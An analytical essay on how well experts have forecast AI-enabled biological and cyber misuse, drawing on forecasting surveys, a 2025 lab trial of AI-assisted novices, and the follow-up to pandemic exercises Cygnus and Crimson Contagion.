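According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median participant thought that AI wouldn't match the top team on a test created by the non-profit SecureBio until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. The forecast was too optimistic by at least five years. AI had probably also gained a second ability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

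Other forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. AISI also underestimated the models that solved its Zero Energy range, even though it had designed the test.

The experts' risk estimates are harder to judge. The table gives their medians.

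| What the experts assumed | Annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular change | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

In these figures, the two safeguards in the last row lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, or about nine-tenths of what AI had added. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, they would save at least 850 lives a year on average. A treasury could compare that with the cost of the screening.

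But the middle two rows seem inconsistent. The experts rated a world in which half of all non-experts can make a live virus as slightly safer than one in which AI does well on a test, though it should be far more dangerous. With 46 answers, a gap of a quarter of a percentage point may mean nothing. Still, the ordering suggests that the experts were recording a general sense that the risk would be several times higher, and that their estimates aren't precise enough for the decimals to matter.

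### A laboratory trial that surprised the forecasters

The virology test measures what an AI knows. Between June and August 2025, the non-profit Active Site tested whether that knowledge would help beginners work with real equipment (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with some of the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

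Each participant worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. Three core tasks, done with a harmless virus, represented the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three core tasks, or 6.6%. With AI, four of 77 did, or 5.2%.

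Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted these results before seeing them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts. Hong and colleagues had also made their own assumptions when they decided how many people to recruit.

| Source of estimate | Success without AI | Success with AI | With AI divided by without |
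|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Every group expected beginners to do better than they did, with and without AI, so these estimates were pessimistic. But in a trial this small, the observed success rate can differ from the true rate by chance. If 12% of beginners could succeed without AI, a group of 76 would still have five or fewer successes about one time in 11, so the forecast for beginners without AI may have been about right. If 27% could succeed with AI, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would be only about one in 280.

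So the forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners with AI would succeed, but it's less clear that they overestimated how much AI helps. Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the ratio in the last column runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The forecasters' estimate of 2.3 lies inside that range.

The virologists' estimates of the success rates were the least accurate, but their medians imply the smallest relative benefit from AI. Their error came mostly from overestimating how easily beginners can learn laboratory work. People who do these tasks every week may have forgotten how long they took to learn. With only 17 virologists, the difference between them and the other forecasters could also be partly chance. Parry and colleagues found that the order of the three groups held in more than 75% of random resamplings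 of the data, which is suggestive but far from certain.

The results for individual tasks were more favorable to AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives success rates for five tasks, two of which were outside the core sequence. The group with AI did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

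The low success rates also left the trial with little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. This was a consequence of pessimism, because they had planned for many more successes than they got. With so few successes, they would have needed more participants to measure an effect.

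### What the forecasters did with the result

The same 77 people had also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. This estimate covers accidents as well as attacks, so it is broader than misuse. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

That median is lower than the earlier study would suggest. The first group of experts had said that the risk would be 1.5% once AI matched the top virology team. AI had done that by April 2025, yet the second group, who made their forecasts no earlier than August, were back at 0.3%. They were different people, and some may not have heard about the test result. Others may have decided that the test mattered less than they once thought. A government therefore can't assume that experts will raise their estimates when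 a condition they named comes true.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked how the results of a repeat trial with newer models would change the forecasters' estimates. If 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

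The forecasters' median estimate of the success rate with AI was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, barely above the 6.6% that people had managed without AI, and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. One trial, with a poor chance of detecting a moderate effect, led them to go from expecting AI to double beginners' success to expecting almost no benefit from models a year newer. This may be an overcorrection.

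*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks, focusing on the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing suitable materials, which made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad advice from the AI had therefore stopped many people before their manual skill was tested. The paper also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

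This wasn't a new trial, and better advice may still leave beginners with contaminated samples. There seem to be no reported results from a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, still relied on the 2025 trial for its evidence on laboratory work. The review reports a much larger benefit on digital tasks, where beginners who used AI were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

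AI's knowledge of biology may now be rising more slowly than its other abilities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no clear leap in the newest OpenAI model compared with earlier ones. But the 2025 trial used much older models, so the 7% forecast has yet to be tested against several later generations.

Scoring estimates in this way is slow. METR, which evaluates AI models and had a researcher help lead the trial, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. METR also warns that such trials may understate how much AI could help a determined attacker, because many participants were slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of them never showed the AI a picture of their work. METR still found the advance forecasts very useful, because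 once people know that beginners failed, they can easily believe that everyone expected it. The same is true of the results of any exercise.

### Forecasts of attacks

Older forecasts of mass-casualty attacks can now be checked against events. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar published a survey of 85 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation. Their median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. None happened. The survey also asked about chemical weapons, and in August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, so the specialists' alarm was not entirely misplaced.

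Ten years later, Boddie, Watson and colleagues published a Delphi study of biological weapons in *Science*. The participants disagreed widely, but on average they put the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years at more than 50%. No such attack in that period is publicly known.

It is tempting to count both as pessimistic errors. The usual way of scoring a probability shows why one result is a weak basis for that. The Brier score is

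$$(p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 20% chance of an attack gets 0.04 if there is none and 0.64 if there is one. Lugar's specialists therefore scored well on nuclear weapons. Events with a 20% chance should fail to happen four times in five, so only a long series of such forecasts could show that 20% was too high.

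A decade without an attack is stronger evidence against a high estimate than against a low one. Suppose one forecaster put the chance of an attack at 20% and another put it at 1%. A quiet decade had an 80% chance on the first estimate and a 99% chance on the second, so it favours the second by a factor of only 1.24. If the first forecaster had said 55%, the factor would be 2.2. The *Science* study's average was therefore probably too high, but the nuclear estimate could easily have been right.

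Experts now give such small risks for AI-enabled epidemics that waiting to see whether one happens is almost useless for judging their estimates. Suppose one expert thinks the annual risk is 0.3% and another thinks it is 1.5%. Each year without an epidemic would raise the odds that the first expert is right, rather than the second, by a factor of about 1.012, so those odds would take about 57 such years to double. A single epidemic would shift the odds towards the second expert by a factor of five.

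A warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Lugar had spent years promoting American programmes to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and one purpose of his survey was to keep attention on the threat. If the forecast led to better locks on a weapons store and those locks stopped a theft, it would look too pessimistic.

### Estimates with no answer yet

The most ambitious recent survey of expert estimates on AI can't be checked against outcomes for years. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. For cyberattacks and weapons, the category closest to AI misuse, the estimated chance stayed above 10% even if everyone took practical, affordable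 precautions.

These figures are far higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's, but they measure something different. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or vast harm to something intangible, such as democracy. A few very costly cyberattacks might reach the financial threshold without killing anyone. MIT also reports the mean probability, which a minority of very worried experts can raise.

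The 18 estimates have surprising implications when taken together. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

The individual answers aren't independent, since one disaster could count under several headings, so the implied figure is lower. But an expert who would be surprised by a figure close to 85% should probably reconsider some of those answers.

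Even in 2031, people will dispute how accurate the forecasts were. The experts made one set assuming no extra precautions and another assuming sensible ones, and the precautions actually taken will probably fall somewhere between the two. Judges would also have to decide whether any damage to democracy was catastrophic, and such damage is harder to measure than deaths or financial losses.

Some forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) will be easier to check. In May and June 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress was slow, and $31 billion if it was rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion for 2025. The FBI's next total will soon allow a comparison, although the forecasts cover all cybercrime, and the total would also rise if a campaign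 persuaded more victims to come forward.

### Estimates of what a government can do

The estimates discussed so far all concern AI or attackers. A government preparing a response also needs to estimate how long its staff would take, how many victims they could help, and what the response would cost. No published estimate of this kind about AI misuse seems to have been checked against a real response.

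The closest forecast in the panel's survey was about whether a government would act at all. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Although this was a government intervention, it didn't count toward the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models. Even a restriction that did count would show only that a government had acted, not whether it had acted quickly or achieved anything.

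Evidence from outside AI suggests that governments tend to be optimistic about their own performance. The British Treasury tells departments to adjust their estimates of a project's cost and duration for "optimism bias", because projects often cost more and take longer than planned. A plan to hire and train 100 AI specialists in a year could easily overrun too. The American military computer centres that wrongly reported weaknesses as fixed are another example of this optimism. Outside ratings of countries, such as the Global Health Security Index, avoid self-reporting but still have to be checked against real emergencies.

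An agency's incentives don't always favour optimism, though. It has reason to look ready before an audit but short of staff when negotiating its budget. A treasury that receives reports from both occasions could ask the agency why they differ.

Governments could score such estimates without waiting for an attack by asking for them before a drill. Suppose 20 agencies each estimate how long they would take at night to reach someone with the authority to shut down a system, giving a range they are 90% sure is right. An evaluator then telephones all 20 at night. If the agencies judge themselves well, about 18 of the results should fall inside their ranges. If only 11 do, and the other nine agencies all took longer than their ranges allowed, the government has learned that its agencies are too confident and roughly how much more time to allow in its plans. The same agencies could then estimate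 how long they would take to do something nobody can rehearse, such as respond to 100 attacks at once, and planners would know how far to trust the answers.

### Whether the errors point one way

In the scored forecasts, experts were too optimistic about when AI would do well on hard tests and whether it could break into a well-defended network, but too pessimistic about how many beginners would succeed in a laboratory with AI's help. These results don't support a general claim that experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI misuse.

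One explanation is that forecasters underestimate what AI can do by itself and overestimate what it can help an inexperienced person do. In the network test the AI carried out every step, while in the laboratory a student had to recognise bad advice and keep cells alive. If this is right, estimates for cyberattacks are more likely to be optimistic than estimates for biological ones, and biological estimates could become optimistic too as machines take over more of the laboratory work. But this explanation is based on a handful of forecasts, and the laboratory result comes from models that are now well over a year old.

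The choice of experts probably matters as well. The 2022 tournament recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, whose staff are likely to have joined because they were already worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's first study invited people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on political questions that resolved within a year or so, and nobody knows whether that skill carries over to events decades away. But selection can't be the whole explanation, because worried people ought to expect dangerous AI early, and the experts in the institute's first study expected it late.

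Incentives can bias expert estimates in either direction. Specialists are more likely to be remembered for dismissing a threat that later kills thousands than for warning of an attack that never comes. Research grants may also favour those who think their subject is urgent. AI developers, by contrast, have an interest in playing down the risk. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which beginners planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some with the company's new model Beam and some with an existing one. The company cited the small sample and one extreme result in concluding that neither model gives beginners material help, but both are reasons to doubt any conclusion from the trial, including that one. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, which should provide better evidence.

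Hong and colleagues also point to research on social science experiments, which found that forecasters overestimate, on average, how much difference a treatment will make. This bias made forecasts too pessimistic in the laboratory trial, where the treatment was access to AI, but it makes them too optimistic when the treatment is a safeguard. It may have affected the experts who thought that safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders would cut the risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. If so, a government that responded to the trial by discounting expert warnings, but not expert estimates of its defences, would be correcting the wrong estimates.

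## Whether past exercises predicted real failures and led to change

Exercises on AI misuse are too recent to have much of a record, but COVID-19 made it possible to compare two large pandemic exercises with a real pandemic: Britain's Exercise Cygnus, held in October 2016, and the United States' Crimson Contagion, held in August 2019. Both governments recorded what went wrong in their exercises, and official investigators later examined what they had done about it. Governments may not act on the failures an exercise predicts, so whether the predictions were right and whether they led to change need to be checked separately.

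### Exercise Cygnus

Over three days, more than 950 people took part in Cygnus, where possible from their usual workplaces. They responded to the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. According to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official account, Britain's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

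Participants noticed a kind of staff shortage that discussions about AI misuse have mostly missed. The organisers told them to assume that 30% to 35% of staff would be absent at any one time, but health service representatives thought the figure could reach 40%, and the Department for Work and Pensions planned for 50%. Ministers and officials expected the armed forces to supply medical staff and drivers, cover for prison officers and help the police, although soldiers would be falling ill too. Public Health England's emergency managers could support the eight local partnerships that took part, but one participant warned that they couldn't do as much in a real pandemic, when every area would need them. The evaluators suggested setting money aside for social care but didn't propose an amount.

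According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, a committee of ministers agreed in February 2017 that officials should plan for several kinds of pandemic, look for more radical ways to control transmission, and consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board then drew up a work plan that left out all three tasks. The board missed its early 2018 deadline and did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and the ministers' committee never met again.

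By June 2020, several months into the pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete. Yet the UK Government's *Annex A* told the public that "actions on all 22 recommendations have been taken forward". Both statements can be true, because an action has been "taken forward" once a department starts it, even if it isn't finished.

The unfinished work included plans for expanding health and social care in an emergency. In its third report, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) concluded that the country's healthcare systems "came close to collapse". Cygnus had exposed one of Britain's main weaknesses more than three years before the pandemic, but the government had done little to fix it.

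### Crimson Contagion

The American exercise lasted four days and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, a new influenza virus had spread from China, and forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the exercise and published its findings in the *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020).

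Unlike most AI exercises, this one produced a cost estimate. Participants estimated that making vaccines alone would cost $6.2 billion, and HHS concluded that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as anyone identified such a virus. It had far less than that available and would have to ask Congress for the money, which could take two months or more. Other countries could buy the masks and medicines in the meantime. HHS recommended a $10 billion contingency fund.

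Participants also didn't know who was in charge. Official plans made HHS the lead agency, but it had no power to give other departments tasks and no money to pay them. Some officials thought HHS led the whole response, while others thought it led only the medical part and FEMA led the rest. During the exercise, both agencies sent briefings to the White House, so people weren't sure which were official.

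GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) reports that HHS and FEMA officials said they had not been able to act on these findings before the pandemic began. They had only about five months, so their inaction is much weaker evidence of neglect than Britain's. But similar findings had been appearing for a decade. GAO examined 19 after-action reports on exercises and real outbreaks from 2009 to 2019 and counted 155 problems that affected more than one department. Of these, 54 involved coordination and 52 involved the handling of information.

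The table compares some of the main findings from the two exercises with what followed.

| Finding | Action before the pandemic | What happened in the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnus: hospitals and social care could not expand enough | Officials left the plans unfinished | Healthcare came close to collapse |
| Cygnus: the government might need to relax many legal rules | Officials drafted a bill | Parliament passed an emergency act within a week, building on the draft |
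| Crimson Contagion: nobody was sure who led | None | Officials wrote a new joint structure in March 2020 |
| Crimson Contagion: medical supplies would run short | None | Global demand overwhelmed suppliers |
| Crimson Contagion: HHS had no ready money | None | Congress approved $8.3 billion on 5 March 2020 |

Congress approved the money ten days after the White House asked for it, faster than participants had feared. But the White House had waited five weeks after the first confirmed American case before asking. A contingency fund would have shortened that delay only if someone had been willing to spend it. HHS had also thought the president was unlikely to declare a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law, but President Trump did so on 13 March 2020. People who remember the exercise for its accurate warnings tend not to mention this mistaken prediction.

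### What both exercises took for granted

Cygnus began in the seventh week of its simulated pandemic, and Crimson Contagion began 47 days after the first simulated American case. The virus was already widespread by then in both exercises, so participants didn't have to decide how to stop its initial spread.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the four UK nations had rehearsed a pandemic caused by a new disease other than influenza. As a result, nobody had practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Public Health England thought of a large outbreak of a dangerous new disease as a few hundred cases. A smaller exercise, Alice, had dealt with such a disease, but officials never considered it alongside Exercise Cygnus to ask how Britain would slow a new disease that was both dangerous and widespread.

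The American scenario was easier to manage than COVID-19 in other ways. In the exercise, the government had a stockpiled vaccine that could serve as a first dose, and common antiviral drugs worked against the virus. In early 2020, it had no COVID-19 vaccine and no common antiviral that worked. HHS had also never rehearsed bringing citizens home during a pandemic. GAO found that when the first flight from Wuhan reached a quarantine facility, the agencies there were unclear about who was in charge.

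Britain planned mainly to cope with a pandemic, whereas officials in South Korea and Taiwan believed they could halt one and had built the laboratories and isolation facilities to try. Mengesha and colleagues blame Britain's failure on planners who did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the virus, which also mattered but was a less basic problem. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that learning from other countries might have avoided the first lockdown, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, said in her statement on its *Module 1 Report* that the government neither applied its 2011 influenza strategy nor adapted it, and eventually abandoned it.

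The influenza scenarios were still useful for problems that most pandemics share, such as crowded hospitals and scarce masks. Britain also benefited from its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, whom it could move to the pandemic response, and had increased its stocks of critical medicines. This supports the planners who favour general capabilities. But measures to contain a new disease were too specific to come from either the influenza scenarios or the no-deal preparations.

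Exercises on AI misuse may have a similar blind spot. The scenarios in NTI's exercise and the Robot Insurgency sessions both began after people had died. Players in such exercises learn little about how a government would notice the first signs of an attack, or whether it could stop the attack at that stage.

### Why findings go unused

An after-action report may not make anyone in particular responsible for acting on its lessons. Public Health England suggested that "the appropriate organisations" review the lessons from Cygnus to see whether further action was appropriate. One lesson, on staff absence, was for "all organisations". Another was for seven departments to work together on managing excess deaths, so a minister would not have known which one to ask if nothing had happened.

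The readiness board gave the work an owner and a deadline, but not enough staff. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, the official in charge of civil emergency planning, warned that the programme still lacked resources. Officials later paused much of it to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Since 2009, the Cabinet Office had moved staff from other work to deal with at least 32 emergencies, and teams that prepare for future crises will keep losing staff this way unless somebody protects their budgets.

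Welsh officials also seem to have decided to do nothing until the British board updated the 2011 strategy, which it never did. In Northern Ireland, an internal email of November 2019 called the civil emergencies branch "not fit for purpose" after years without investment.

Secrecy kept the findings from people who could have used them. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, saw the Cygnus report only after another organisation took legal action in 2020. It didn't learn about Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". The American report carried an instruction to keep it in a locked container when unattended, and the public obtained it through a freedom of information request in September 2020.

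Organisations lose experience when people change jobs. The Cygnus evaluators noticed that local responders relied on memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and that their organisations were losing those memories. Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018 and was reassured that a board existed to handle the exercise's lessons, but the board stopped meeting four months later. American records of exercises are incomplete. GAO found 74 exercises on biological incidents between 2009 and 2019 but could get detailed information on only 42. In some cases nobody had written an after-action report, and in others officials couldn't find one.

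Real incidents seem to prompt governments to change more than exercises do. South Korea built up its testing and isolation capacity after an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS. The Pentagon created its network defence task force 18 months after the Eligible Receiver exercise, but hackers had broken into Pentagon computers in the meantime. These are only a few cases, and governments ignore real incidents too.

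Baroness Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. She also said governments should publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and within six months an action plan setting out who will do what. She gave the four governments six months to respond to her report, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. In its list of updates from June 2025, the UK Government (2025) marked a recommendation on publishing preparedness reports as closed, but not the ones on holding exercises and publishing their findings.

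In the United States, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) was still proposing automatic emergency funding in August 2026, seven years after Crimson Contagion. The proposal covers disease monitoring and testing, so it is narrower than the fund HHS wanted, but it addresses the same funding delay.

Exercise reports on AI misuse are harder to publish than those on influenza, because attackers could use them to find undefended hospitals. Hallett's recommendation allows governments to withhold reports on national security grounds, and they could apply that exception to almost every exercise on cyberattacks. A government could keep the weaknesses secret and still publish how many findings it had accepted, how many had funding and someone responsible for them, and how many were overdue. Those figures would have revealed the problems with the follow-up to Cygnus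 by the end of 2018.

### Readiness scores and training studies

If exercises predict failures so unevenly, a government might prefer an outside rating. The Global Health Security Index, an expert-based score of how ready countries are for epidemics, came out in October 2019, just before COVID-19. Researchers soon began comparing its scores with COVID-19 death rates.

Most published comparisons found that the Global Health Security Index had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* that neither readiness score was correlated with how quickly countries detected the coronavirus or how many people died. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similar conclusion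 about the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

The answer depends heavily on the date, though. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, calculated the correlation ($r$, from −1 to 1) between scores and deaths per person in Britain and the larger countries of the European Union. A useful index should give a negative $r$, because better-prepared countries should have fewer deaths.

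| When he measured deaths | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |

The index scores were the same throughout. Early on, the virus may have reached busy, well-connected countries first, and countries with good laboratories may have counted more of their deaths. By July 2021, vaccines and better treatment had had time to make a difference. The index looks better at the last date than at the first, so both its defenders and its critics could choose a date that supported their view.

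Results from American states were similarly mixed. Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, compared two readiness scores with deaths in three periods of 2020. In the first period, states with higher scores had higher reported death rates. In the second, a higher score on one of the two measures was associated with lower excess mortality, meaning deaths above the normal number for the time of year. He found no other significant links. In July 2026, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, still described the differences in excess mortality between countries as incompletely explained. Losses from AI misuse would be similarly hard to predict from a readiness score, because they would depend on whom the attackers chose as well as on how well the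 government responded.

Research on exercises mostly measures their immediate effects on participants. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites studies in which exercises improved health workers' teamwork, knowledge and confidence. One team of researchers tested participants before and after training and scored their skills against a checklist. These benefits are real, but confidence is a poor guide to readiness. During Cygnus, officials posted a practice message telling the public that the UK was "well prepared" for the imaginary virus, but the exercise led evaluators to conclude that it was not.

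In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) searched studies from 2013 to June 2024 for practices that improve exercises. But a government deciding whether to pay for exercises at all needs to know whether people who took part did better in the next emergency than those who didn't.

Only 8 of 42 local partnerships took part in Cygnus, so researchers could check whether those eight coped better in 2020 than the other 34. The comparison would be imperfect, because six of the eight had already exercised their influenza plans in the previous two years and may have been unusually keen. The organisers could have avoided this problem by choosing participants at random from the volunteers.

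### AI misuse in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. That autumn, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and the FBI also issued a warning. These events partly test what players in AI exercises had predicted would hold governments back.

Governments' dependence on developers was a real constraint. The company itself restricted Mythos Preview, and the European officials had worried about having to rely on a developer's judgment like this. But the US government's decision in June to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models shows that a government can also impose limits. This weakens the concern that governments lack authority, at least over companies within their reach. It doesn't resolve the problem of open-weight models, which removed the officials'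 leverage in the second half of the European exercises.

The autumn attacks built up over weeks, so they also fit the officials' concern about thresholds. The two agencies' warnings show that the agencies had noticed the change, but not whether anyone had agreed in advance how bad the situation would have to get before the cabinet met. The European officials had also said that specific advice to the organisations most at risk was more useful than a broad warning. Judging the autumn warnings by that standard would require knowing which hospitals and companies received instructions they could follow, and whether they received them before they were attacked.

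In October, G7 finance ministers agreed to exercises that address the weak international coordination several groups of players had complained about. So far the ministers have only promised to look for problems, and Britain's experience with Cygnus is a reason to ask now who will fix them. Players in almost every exercise had wanted more specialists, yet CISA had been losing staff.

None of this shows that an exercise caused a response. The US government could have suspended access to the models even if nobody had ever held an exercise. It is also too early to say which constraints did the most damage, because public statements are unreliable evidence. The British government's public account of Cygnus suggested that all 22 recommendations were being dealt with. Only an inquiry with access to minutes, internal emails and a progress table showed otherwise, and its first report came out more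 than four years after the pandemic began. A similar investigation of the 2026 attacks would have to establish when agencies first saw the rise, how long they took to warn people, and how many victims asked for help and had to wait.

### What a fair test would record

An exercise that lists many weaknesses will nearly always include some that later appear in a real crisis, so the correct warnings from Cygnus or Crimson Contagion can look more impressive than they are. Suppose that 100 different things could go wrong in a crisis and that ten of them do. A list of 20 weaknesses chosen at random would include two of the ten on average, and would include at least one about 90% of the time. A random list of 60 would include six on average, so six correct warnings from a list that long would be no better than chance.

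Vague findings make this worse. About two-thirds of GAO's 155 findings were problems with coordination and information, and GAO found both again in the response to COVID-19. An exercise that reports poor coordination is therefore very likely to be right about the next crisis, whatever it is. That makes the finding a weak prediction, though it may still be worth acting on. HHS's estimate that it would need $10 billion, and might have to wait two months for it, is a better prediction because events could have proved it wrong.

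To allow a fair test, the organisers of an exercise on AI misuse should write down several things at the end and give a dated copy to someone outside the government department concerned:

- Specific failures they expect, with probabilities. For example, they might give a 70% chance that if 20 hospitals lose their computers in one week, at least five will wait more than three days for specialist help.
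- What they expect to work. Otherwise nobody can count the occasions when the exercise made the government look readier than it was.
- What the scenario took for granted, such as a cooperative developer or an attack that someone has already detected.
- Who is responsible for each repair, what it will cost and when it is due.

They should also ask a few specialists who did not attend to spend an afternoon reading the government's plans and list the weaknesses they expect. If the specialists predict the failures in the next attack as well as the exercise did, the exercise wasn't needed to find the weaknesses, though it may still have been good training. People who know nothing about the exercise should decide which failures occurred, because those who ran it will be tempted to stretch their findings to fit.

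Findings that somebody acted on are the hardest to score because a warning that prevents a failure can look mistaken, as with forecasts. An independent auditor should therefore check regularly which repairs are finished, so that there is a recent record when an attack begins. If the attack then succeeds against the unrepaired weaknesses but not the repaired ones, the exercise deserves credit for identifying both.

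Even then, officials may have completed the easiest recommendations first. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus when COVID-19 arrived, while the UK-wide record listed only eight as complete by June 2020. But Scotland's unfinished items included expanding social care and fit-testing protective equipment, two of the things it would soon need most.
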